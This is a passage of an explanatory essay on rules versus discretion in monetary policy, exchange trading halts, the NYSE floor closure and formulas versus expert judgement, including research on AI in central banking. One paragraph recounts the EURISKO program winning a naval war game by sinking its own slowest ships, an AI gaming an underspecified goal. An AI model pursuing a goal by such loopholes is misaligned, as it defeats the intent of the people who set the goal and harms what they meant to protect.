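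He writes that a crisis "may be the worst time to deviate from rules", because people need to know what the authorities will do next. He thinks the 2008 bailouts made matters worse by leaving everyone to guess who would be rescued. In his view, a central bank with a strategy can still lend to banks during a run, as long as it does so predictably. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that rules mean doing nothing, but it stretches the word "rule" far beyond a formula with two variables.

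In a debate with Taylor, Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, argued for discretion by saying he would rather his doctor's advice respond to his illness than be predictable. Taylor answered that medicine has improved partly because doctors use checklists, and that patients usually suffer when doctors skip steps. Each is partly right. The crew of US Airways flight 1549 were working from a checklist, but they did better by taking one step early.

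Mishkin gives five objections to a fixed formula. It needs a reliable model of the economy, a stable economy, foresight of every contingency and some way of including judgement, and it assumes that policymakers are less trustworthy than the rule. His example of instability is the Swiss National Bank, which adopted a target for the growth of the monetary base (roughly, cash plus banks' deposits at the central bank) in 1980. In 1988 a new payment system and new liquidity requirements meant that banks needed much smaller deposits. This changed the relationship that the target relied on and made the target far too loose, but the central bank kept to it and inflation rose above 5 per cent.

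Mishkin's main evidence for judgement is the start of the financial crisis. Lending between banks seized up in August 2007, while the economy was still growing and inflation was rising. Between the second and fourth quarters of that year, the rate prescribed by the Taylor rule rose by 0.38 percentage points, while the Fed cut its rate by 0.75 points. By the second quarter of 2008, the Fed's rate was 2 per cent and the rule's was still around 4. Mishkin argues that following the rule would have made the recession deeper and might have led to falling prices. He was on the Fed's rate-setting committee for the early part of the crisis and acknowledges the conflict of interest. The comparison is still strong, because the trouble was in the banks and the rule doesn't include bank lending.

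Taylor replies that between 2003 and 2005 the Fed kept rates below the level his rule prescribed, and that this helped cause the crisis. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, disagrees. If Taylor is right, the Fed's use of judgement in ordinary times helped create the emergency that it later had to use judgement to handle. Economists have not settled this, partly because the answer depends on which version of the rule they use.

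Mishkin proposes *constrained discretion*, in which the central bank publicly commits to an inflation target and explains how it will change its plans if the economy changes, but sets the rate by judgement. Taylor objects that a goal is not a rule, since it leaves open what the bank will do to reach it. As a compromise, Lacker and Plosser, two former presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, suggest that the Fed routinely refer to the rules when it discusses where rates are going, without tying itself to any of them. In early 2022 that would have forced the committee to explain in public why its rate was roughly four to seven percentage points below its own benchmarks.

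Republicans in Congress went further, and the House passed a bill that would have made the Fed report a "directive" rule of this type. *Should monetary policy be run by a formula?*, an opinion piece from the think tank Brookings, objects that any rule would be a "straightjacket" in a catastrophe like that of 2008. The objection applies most strongly to a law that fixed the interest rate. Asking the Fed to report a rule and explain departures from it works more like an escape clause, which permits a departure in stated circumstances and usually with some penalty. Opponents could still fear that explaining departures to Congress would expose the Fed to the political pressure a rule is supposed to protect it from.

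Someone also has to choose the formula. Brookings cites Bernanke, who argued in 2015 that a different measure of inflation and more weight on output would have given even lower rates than the Fed had set. If inflation is 1.5 per cent and output is 4 per cent below potential, Taylor's formula gives a rate of 1.25 per cent, but doubling the weight on the output gap from 0.5 to 1 gives −0.75. Choosing between those weights means judging how much unemployment matters, and somebody has to do that before the rule can be used. Different rules still give different rates. In June 2026 a newsletter, *Monetary Rules Report* (fedagenda, 2026), put the original Taylor rule at 5.91 per cent, a modified version at 4.11 and two rules based on total spending at 3.86 and 3.69, while the Fed's range was 3.5 to 3.75.

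### Danielsson's case against AI in a crisis

A learned model could use far more information than Taylor's formula, including the news from which the committee learned of the pandemic. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics has argued for several years that such models will help central banks with most of their work but fail them in a crisis. His VoxEU column with colleagues, *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, describes a hypothetical "Bank of England Bot" that is highly successful on 999 days out of 1,000. Danielsson and his colleagues expect such a system to be useful for monetary policy, by collecting data and improving forecasts, but have far more doubts about its use in preventing and managing financial crises.

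*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) sets out the reasons. The first is that crises are rare. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, fifty years of records from all 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, would contain about 44 crises, many of them part of the 2008 crisis. Each crisis also differs in its details, since the authorities guard against a repeat of the last one. The 2008 crisis came through American home loans that banks had packaged into complicated securities, and nobody knew which data to collect until it was too late.

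Goals are a further difficulty, because everyone agrees in advance that the authorities should prevent a collapse, but not on who should bear the losses, whether to suspend a law, or which bank to let fail. Ministers, regulators and bankers settle these questions in a few days, often using previously confidential information. For example, Sweden's central bank devised a way of splitting failed banks into a good and a bad part in 1992, and Switzerland changed its law to rescue Credit Suisse in 2023. A machine needs a goal before it can look for the best action. Danielsson and Uthemann describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that had not been told to spare its own ships and won a naval war game by sinking the slowest ones so that the rest of the fleet could move faster.

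The remaining reason is that markets react to attempts to control them. Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when the authorities use it for control, which economists call Goodhart's law. Before the 1970s, for example, high inflation tended to accompany low unemployment. When governments tried to lower unemployment by raising inflation, people came to expect the inflation, as in Kydland and Prescott's argument, and the pattern broke down. A model trained on the old pattern would have recommended even more inflation. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that a model can learn such reactions from data that include past policy changes, but not the reaction to a policy that nobody has tried.

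They offer six criteria for deciding where an authority should use AI:

| Task | Data | Do the rules change? | Goals | Who decides | Responsibility | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, consumer protection | Ample | Hardly | Clear | One authority | Mostly clear | Small |
| Banks' everyday risks, routine forecasting | Ample | Hardly | Mostly clear | One authority | Clear | Moderate |
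| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Mostly one | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Completely | Complex | Several | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global crisis | Very rare or none | Completely | Complex and conflicting | Several, in many countries | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

Setting interest rates in an ordinary year falls somewhere in the middle. The goals are fairly clear and the data are plentiful, but the committee decides only eight times a year and a mistake can affect the whole country.

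Danielsson and Uthemann admit that much of the argument applies to people as well. Human regulators also missed the danger in 2008, and they have no more crises to learn from than a machine does. Danielsson and Uthemann claim a narrower advantage for people, who can agree on a new goal across institutions and change a law in a weekend, with authority that the public accepts. In their table, AI still has plenty to do in a crisis, gathering information and working through the consequences of each option.

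### When the people are too slow

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect crises that used to take days or weeks to take minutes or hours if AI systems decide how banks respond to shocks. When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to stay in the market or run, by selling risky assets and hoarding cash. The first to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. If AI systems make that choice, a human in the loop at the central bank would be too slow, and banks' systems that expected a slow response would have a reason to run earlier.

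Bank runs are already fast without AI. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, mostly by phone and computer. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, but did not announce until Sunday evening that they would protect all its depositors and lend to other banks on easy terms. The weekend provided a pause, much as a trading halt does on a stock exchange.

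Danielsson and Uthemann propose lending that starts automatically, on terms agreed beforehand, when market indicators reach a set level. They also suggest that a central bank's own AI might test responses and carry out the best one, with people at most supervising. Automatic lending is like emergency braking because it responds to the danger whatever its cause. Guaranteed help might even prevent a run, so that the central bank would never have to lend.

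Banks that know they will be able to borrow can take more risk. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit this by demanding good collateral and lending less than the collateral is worth. That protects the central bank's money, but if a trigger is fixed in advance, traders who would profit from pushing the market just past it could try to do so. The indicators must also be the right ones for a crisis that nobody has seen. Their two papers are consistent only if a simple trigger can detect an emergency whose details no one can predict. This is plausible for a sudden shortage of cash, which looks much the same in every panic, but much less so for banks that are slowly becoming insolvent.

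### Language models on the committee

In *FOMC In Silico* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair used language models to simulate the Fed's interest-rate committee. Each AI agent represented one member, with a profile based on that person's background, past positions and public statements. The agents received current economic data and news, formed a view on the interest rate, discussed it and voted. For the July 2025 meeting, the simulated rate was close to the real one, which the committee left at 4.25 to 4.5 per cent. When the researchers added political pressure to the scenario, the agents disagreed more.

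Simulating a committee is a useful way to explore how its members might split, but it is thin evidence that a model could set rates. The markets also expected no change that July, so a forecast that rates would stay the same would have done as well. The agents imitate particular people, so they would probably reproduce those people's mistakes. A harder test would be to simulate a committee in March 2020 or the middle of 2021, but current models were trained on text about what happened next, and it is difficult to remove that knowledge.

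Kazinnik had earlier used ChatGPT to simulate a bank run in *Bank Run, Interrupted* (2023). She described invented depositors to the model and asked how each would respond to bad news about their bank. How readily they withdrew their money depended on the person described. Central banks could use such a simulation to test announcements cheaply. However, simulated depositors have no savings to lose, and only a comparison with a real run could show whether their answers are realistic.

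*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Fed economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, is the most direct test of Danielsson's fear that AI systems will all move together. It repeats with language models a laboratory experiment on herding that other researchers had run with people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own hints than people had and followed the crowd less, which suggests fewer bubbles. But when told explicitly to maximise profit, they could be led into herding where that was the profitable choice. The original experiment concerned trading in calm conditions, with a separate hint for each trader, whereas banks in a real panic would receive much the same news, perhaps through the same few models.

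Central banks have so far used AI only as an aid. Economists at the European Central Bank use a machine-learning model to check their inflation forecasts. Michele Bullock, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that her bank was not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy. The Bank of England's financial stability committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and make a shock worse.

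Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that advising and deciding will stay separate. Committees come to trust a system that is right many times in a row, and they stop looking for alternatives. If the system then presents a choice between one sensible option and one disaster, the committee approves the decision without really making it. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities take advice from several systems trained on different data, and avoid using the same system as the banks they supervise.

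## Stock exchanges with automatic halts and human floor traders

The regulators who closed Silicon Valley Bank had a weekend to decide what to do next. Exchanges have no such pause when share prices plunge during a working day, so they have written rules that create one by stopping trading, which is their form of safe stop. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also keeps people on a trading floor who can step in when a price looks wrong. Most American rules on halts date back to an afternoon in 2010 when shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, briefly sold for one cent.

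### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day on May 6, 2010, because of worries about Greek debt. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and for shares, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 pm New York time to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted protection against a further fall. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

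The program's rule was to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. The rule did not depend on the price or on how long the sale was taking. Sellers pace orders by volume because a busy market can usually absorb more. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands many times.

The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They soon began passing the contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, by the time the price turned. Earlier that year the company had sold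 75,000 contracts partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time. That sale took more than five hours, an average of less than 250 contracts a minute.

By 2:45 buyers' standing orders for the E-mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Duffy (2010), the CME's chairman, told the Senate that the price then dropped another 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in half a second. The drop set off a rule called Stop Price Logic, which checks whether the next trades would trigger a chain of automatic sell orders. The exchange stopped matching orders for five seconds but kept accepting new ones.

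When trading restarted, buyers came back and the price began to climb. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on anyone switching it off. Like emergency braking, the rule operated without a diagnosis, because five seconds is too short for a person to find out what has gone wrong. One case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned at that price anyway.

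### A slow market beside fast ones

Individual shares kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after unusual price moves, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Each firm's precaution was reasonable, but the firms paused at about the same time, much as Waymo's cars did in the blackout, leaving few buyers.

When a share moved too fast, the NYSE switched it from automatic trading to a slower auction that floor staff could manage. According to the CME Group, the exchange switched Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10. But the other American exchanges did not have to slow down too, so orders went to them instead. Procter & Gamble, which had been trading at about $60, reached $39.37 in 83 seconds, and Accenture fell to one cent within two minutes. The one-cent price was a placeholder from firms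 that had to offer a price at all times but did not want to trade.

The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 pm. Officials chose that threshold after the event, so someone who had bought at 59 per cent below kept the bargain while someone who had bought at 61 per cent below lost it. Leaving such decisions to people afterwards has a drawback, because buyers who suspect that officials may cancel their trades have less reason to step in.

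Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex distributes market data, disputed the regulators' account and called the fund's program a red herring. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed, but under either explanation the rules had the same gap, because they let other exchanges carry on trading when one slowed down.

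### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator for shares, approved a trial in which all exchanges would pause trading in a share whose price moved sharply. On 31 May 2012 it approved two more lasting measures, which the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains to investors.

The first, called "limit up-limit down", sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is usually 5 per cent either way, and wider near the start and end of the day. At 5 per cent, a share averaging $60 may trade only between $57 and $63. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds without a trade, every exchange stops trading that share for five minutes. Orders therefore cannot move to another exchange during a halt, as they did in 2010, and the band rules out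 one-cent trades.

The second measure stops the whole market. The exchanges had adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of the previous October, and in 2012 they revised the thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13% | The same, once more |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

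People have repeatedly had to correct the thresholds for market-wide halts. The early thresholds were set in points on the Dow Jones index, so they became smaller percentage falls as the index rose. On 27 October 1997 they closed the market after a fall of about 7 per cent, which many people thought was an overreaction. The exchanges then moved to percentages, starting at 10. In the Flash Crash the Dow fell by about 9 per cent, which did not trigger a market-wide halt. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), published by IEX, another American exchange, recalls a consensus that a halt would have been better. The S&P 500 had fallen by about 8.6 per cent at its lowest, enough to trigger a halt under the present rule.

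### 1,278 halts in a morning

The price bands had their hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, after a global sell-off set off by fears about China's economy. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell by more than 5 per cent before the market opened. E-mini futures fell by 5 per cent, the limit below which they could not trade.

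Nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading on the NYSE at 9:30 am, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because trading firms buy the fund when it is too cheap and sell the shares inside it. That morning, people on the floor were still working out opening prices for many of those shares. The firms could not calculate what the funds were worth, so they bought less, and the funds' prices collapsed. Trading was then halted 1,278 times.

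Accounts differ on how many of the halts involved funds. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that all of them were in 327 funds, whereas an SEC official cited in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that more than 80 per cent involved exchange-traded products. Either way, trading in a typical fund in that group stopped three or four times.

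The bands can cause repeated halts because they slow a recovery as well as a fall. If a fund's shares are worth $96 but have dropped to $70 for lack of buyers, a band of 10 per cent, as was usual just after the opening, lets them rise only to $77 before trading pauses. If trading reopens at $77, the next limit is $84.70, and the one after that $93.17. The shares need three pauses, or at least 15 minutes, to get back to a price that everyone might have agreed on at once. Anyone who sells in the meantime loses money because of the rule.

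A survey reported by InvestmentNews found that fund providers, trading firms and exchange officials agreed that the bands should change, but not on how. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that differences in when and how exchanges responded had made matters worse. The exchanges then adopted a common procedure for reopening. A paused share now restarts in an auction on its home exchange. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price, the exchange waits longer and widens the range of permitted prices.

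### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

The 7 per cent rule was not triggered until the pandemic, when it halted the market four times in eight trading days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) gives the times of the halts.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | Rose to 5.5% down, then fell back | −7.6% |
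| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | Recovered somewhat, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | Reopened lower, recovered, fell again in the last 35 minutes | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | Fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening bell, before the opening auctions for most of the 500 companies. Traders normally use E-mini futures to judge where share prices will open, but these had already hit their 5 per cent limit overnight. Traders could not tell from them whether the market expected shares to fall by 6 per cent or by 12, so the futures limit left them without information they needed to cope with the halt. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent and arranged for futures to restart ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that traders have five minutes of futures prices before shares reopen.

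The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. The SEC made them permanent in 2022. The group consisted of the exchanges, which run the halts, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. A more serious drawback is that it had no similar market without halts to compare with. In three of the four cases the market ended the day below the level at which it had stopped, which might mean that the halt failed or that it prevented something worse.

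### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. If the market is down 6 per cent, an investor who needs cash today risks being locked in by waiting, so it makes sense to sell now. If many people reason this way, the market reaches a 7 per cent fall sooner than it would have without the rule. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The clearest case comes from China, which on 1 January 2016 introduced a 15-minute trading halt when an index of 300 large companies fell by 5 per cent, and closure for the day when it fell by 7 per cent. On 7 January the index fell by 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of opening, and the fall had reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six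 in the United States, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell.

According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, price falls in March 2020 were large and appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. This is weaker evidence of a magnet effect than it seems, because falls that slow down at 5 or 6 per cent never reach the threshold. Those that do reach it will tend to be the ones that were speeding up, whether or not there is a magnet effect. On 4 April 2025, for example, the S&P 500 fell nearly 6 per cent without reaching the threshold.

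The World Federation of Exchanges looked at trading records around the four halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them, and that returns on average stabilised after trading resumed. The federation is the exchanges' trade body, but its finding on trading before the halts tests the theory more directly than the speed of the fall does. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices moved more and trading cost more immediately after reopening, but that people also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. On balance, the American halts probably did not cause a rush, though four halts in one month are a small sample.

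### Halts in 2026

South Korea has lately used market-wide halts far more than the United States. Trading stops for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down at least 8 per cent for one minute. The halt of 7 July 2026 was the sixth that year and only the twelfth ever (India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026)). The eighth of the year came on 29 July, when investors doubted that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). Another came on 15 October, when the index closed 7.57 per cent down (UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026)).

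Korea also has a gentler measure, the "sidecar", which suspends only program trading. On 7 July the exchange used it at 10:23 am to block programmed selling for five minutes, but the index still reached the 8 per cent threshold at 1:51 pm. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause had been enough to stop the fall because nothing about the companies had changed and the market only lacked buyers. Korean investors were selling because they thought chip makers were worth less, and a pause gave them no reason to change their minds.

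The fund problem of 2015 could also return, this time across borders. UA.News notes that American funds holding Korean shares may keep trading while trading in Seoul is halted, so the funds' prices can drift from the value of those shares.

In the United States the S&P 500 fell 4.36 per cent on 5 November 2026 (finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026)) and 3.7 per cent on 20 November (WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026)). Both falls were well short of the level that triggers a halt. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) reports that three days later, after the chip maker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Nasdaq-100 futures rose until they reached their 7 per cent limit ten minutes before the market opened. The market-wide halt for shares applies only to falls.

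### The NYSE without its floor

The people who work on the NYSE's floor are floor brokers, who trade for clients, and designated market makers, who each look after a list of shares, keep trading orderly, and oversee the auctions that open and close the day. On 18 March 2020, the day of the fourth halt, the exchange's owner announced that it would close the floor from Monday 23 March, after several employees tested positive for Covid-19. Electronic trading continued, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) explains.

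Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure as an experiment. Comparing NYSE shares before and after would have been useless, because every share was harder to trade in late March. They therefore compared the change in NYSE shares with the change in control shares listed on Nasdaq, which has no floor:

effect of the closure = change in NYSE shares − change in control shares

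Suppose, with invented figures, that the cost of trading rose from 4 cents a share to 12 on the NYSE and from 4 to 10 in the control group. The pandemic would account for six cents of the NYSE's eight-cent rise, and the closure of the floor for the other two. This method, called *difference in differences*, works if trading costs in the two groups would have changed by the same amount had the floor stayed open.

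The spread, which is the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell at a given moment, widened for NYSE shares relative to the controls. Pricing errors, meaning how far trades stray from a share's underlying value, also rose. UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* reports that they rose by 2 to 6 per cent, a real but modest effect. If a share normally trades 5 cents away from its underlying value, the closure would make that 5.1 to 5.3 cents. An earlier version of the study, summarised in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, also found greater volatility, and the effects were strongest in the opening and closing auctions.

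The floor reopened in stages, with a limited number of brokers returning on 26 May and some of the market makers in June. The two stages brought back different people, so Brogaard and colleagues used them to look for the reason. They concluded that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information. Roesch told the University at Buffalo, where he teaches, that another reason is the latitude clients can give a broker. A client might tell a broker to hold off if a large seller seems to be about, which is hard to put into an electronic order.

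### What one closure can show

The NYSE floor closed in late March 2020, on the same day that the Federal Reserve announced it would buy companies' bonds, so the effect of the closure is hard to isolate. The NYSE lists more banks, oil companies and manufacturers than Nasdaq, and the announcement may have affected them differently from technology companies. Comparing the two exchanges controls for events that affected both equally, but not for events that affected one more than the other. The broker CAPIS made a similar point in *The Post-Floor Closure Debrief* (2020). Spreads on S&P 500 shares were still 53 per cent above their January level, and the firm thought it hard to blame any single cause.

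The reopenings make coincidence less likely because they came two and three months later, in a calmer market. But they were partial, and the few people who returned worked under distancing rules that limited the conversations the researchers think mattered.

Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* describes a study in which the NYSE claimed that its floor traders save investors millions of dollars a day, but the exchange uses its floor to distinguish itself from competitors. The article also reports that the NYSE did not lose a significant share of its business when the floor closed.

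The closure also did not compare people with algorithms, because market-making firms still had staff supervising their systems from elsewhere and brokers could still telephone. The exchange lost a room in which people could talk to each other. The study measures how much that room improved prices over ordinary days and weeks, but defenders of human judgement usually claim that people matter most in a crisis. The floor's record in crises is mixed. In August 2015 its careful opening procedure left fund traders without prices for many shares, and in 2010 its slower auctions had no effect on the exchanges where prices were collapsing. The floor was still open during all four market-wide halts in March 2020, so nobody has seen how the American market would come through one without it.

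## People who overrule an algorithm, and people who come to depend on one

The comparison with driving assumes that a driver who overrules the machine can tell a real exception from an imagined one, and still has the skill to act on it. The closure of the exchange floor did not show how often traders are right when they disagree with a computer. Psychologists and economists have tested people's ability to recognise exceptions since the 1950s, by comparing their judgements with formulas. The evidence on skill is newer and more limited.

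### Meehl's broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the best-known example of a real exception in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula based on a man's habits predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg predicts that he will stay at home. The formula leaves out broken legs because its data include too few of them to estimate their effect. The observer can tell without data that a man with a broken leg will probably miss the film.

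Meehl offered this as a concession, because he thought formulas usually did better. In nearly all of the 20 or so comparisons he found, the formula did as well as the expert or better. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because the fact is certain and its effect is nearly certain. An interviewer who senses that a candidate lacks drive may be wrong about the candidate and about whether drive matters in the job. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions.

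This can easily happen. Suppose a formula is right about 900 people in every 1,000, and an observer overrules 40 per cent of its wrong predictions and 10 per cent of its right ones. She is four times as likely to overrule a wrong prediction as a right one, so she clearly has some ability to spot errors. But she corrects 40 predictions and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent.

| Formula is right | Wrong predictions she objects to | Right predictions she objects to | Corrected, per 1,000 | Spoiled, per 1,000 | Accuracy after overrides |
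|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 10% | 40 | 90 | 85% |
| 90% | 20% | 1% | 20 | 9 | 91.1% |
| 70% | 40% | 10% | 120 | 70 | 75% |

If the formula is right in a share *a* of cases, and she objects to a share *d* of its wrong predictions and *f* of its right ones, her overrides help only when

d × (1 − a) > f × a

The better the formula, the stronger the evidence she needs before overruling it. In the second row she overrules it only on strong evidence, so she misses four out of five of its mistakes but still improves the result a little. In the third row the formula is poor, so the careless overruling that made the result worse in the first row improves it.

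### Formulas against experts

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with a formula or some other fixed procedure, mostly in predicting people's health or behaviour. The fixed procedures were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the procedure was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the expert in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, they were about equally accurate. This pattern held regardless of the experts' experience, and the experts did worse relative to the procedures when the evidence included an interview.

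In 1996 Grove and Meehl examined the eight studies in which the experts clearly won. In seven of them the experts had information that the formula did not, as Meehl's example would suggest. Other reviewers have concluded that people are good at collecting information and poor at combining it. A nurse may notice that a patient has become confused, which no formula can do by itself, but a formula may then combine this with the patient's age and blood pressure better than the nurse can.

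These comparisons mostly involve ordinary patients, students or prisoners, and the formulas came from data on similar people. The comparisons are strong evidence against relying on experts for routine predictions. They provide much less evidence about conditions that nobody foresaw, where a formula has no relevant data and would do well just to match the experts.

### Hiring managers and a job test

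In practice, people usually see a formula's answer and may overrule it, rather than competing with it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that began using an online test to choose staff for one type of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

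The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Departures were expensive because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. In the 2017 revision of the paper, workers hired with the test stayed just over 25 per cent longer, compared with 15 per cent in an earlier draft.

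The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. Some managers had more chances to do this than others, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow was hired over two greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the manager's rate is a third. The average rate in the 15 firms was 22 per cent.

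Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, a manager whose rate of exceptions to the test was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

The researchers could test some of the innocent explanations for this result. One is that managers hired yellow applicants only after every green one had turned the job down, which the records could not show directly because they covered hires but not job offers. The pattern held, however, when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. Another is that the green applicants in a particular batch were weak and the manager could see it. Some of those green applicants were hired at the same place later, and they stayed about 4 per cent longer than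 the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference small enough to be chance. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one and were hired later stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one did. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, because in the six firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions brought no visible gain.

Still, a manager who made only two or three exceptions a year might have had a good reason each time. The recruiters also had little chance to improve, because they generally did not supervise the people they had chosen. Hoffman and colleagues warn that judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, where an interviewer has more to find out.

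### Bail judges and a risk score

A bail judge decides whether an accused person awaits trial at home or in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges were to consider only whether a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. A tool gave each defendant points for factors such as age, previous convictions and pending charges, converted the points into scores from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention.

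The judges overruled the tool in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the people it would have detained and detained 12 per cent of those it would have released. A judge who releases more people may simply be more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80 per cent with the lowest scores had been released instead.

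The tool would have released some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done if they had been free. The researchers inferred it from the differences between judges. Defendants went before whichever judge was on duty, so all the judges saw much the same mixture of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that one judge releases 70 per cent of defendants, and 12 per cent of those released miss court or are arrested. For a judge who releases 80 per cent the figure is 13 per cent, and for one who releases 90 per cent it is 14. Extending the line to 100 per cent suggests that 15 per cent of all defendants would miss court or be arrested if everyone were released.

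The same figures show that the strictest judge tended to detain the riskier defendants. Out of every 100 defendants, 15 would have got into trouble if released, and 8.4 of them were among the 70 she let go. The other 6.6 must have been among the 30 she detained, a rate of 22 per cent, against 12 per cent for the people she released.

In the real city the line was almost flat. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again, and the researchers estimated that the figure would have been 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. Taken literally, this means the people the judges detained were safer than those they released, and would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent. But the 14.7 per cent estimate could be wrong by two points in either direction, so the detained people's rate could be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent. Releasing everyone would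 also have led to more offences in total, even at a lower rate, because more people would have been free to commit them.

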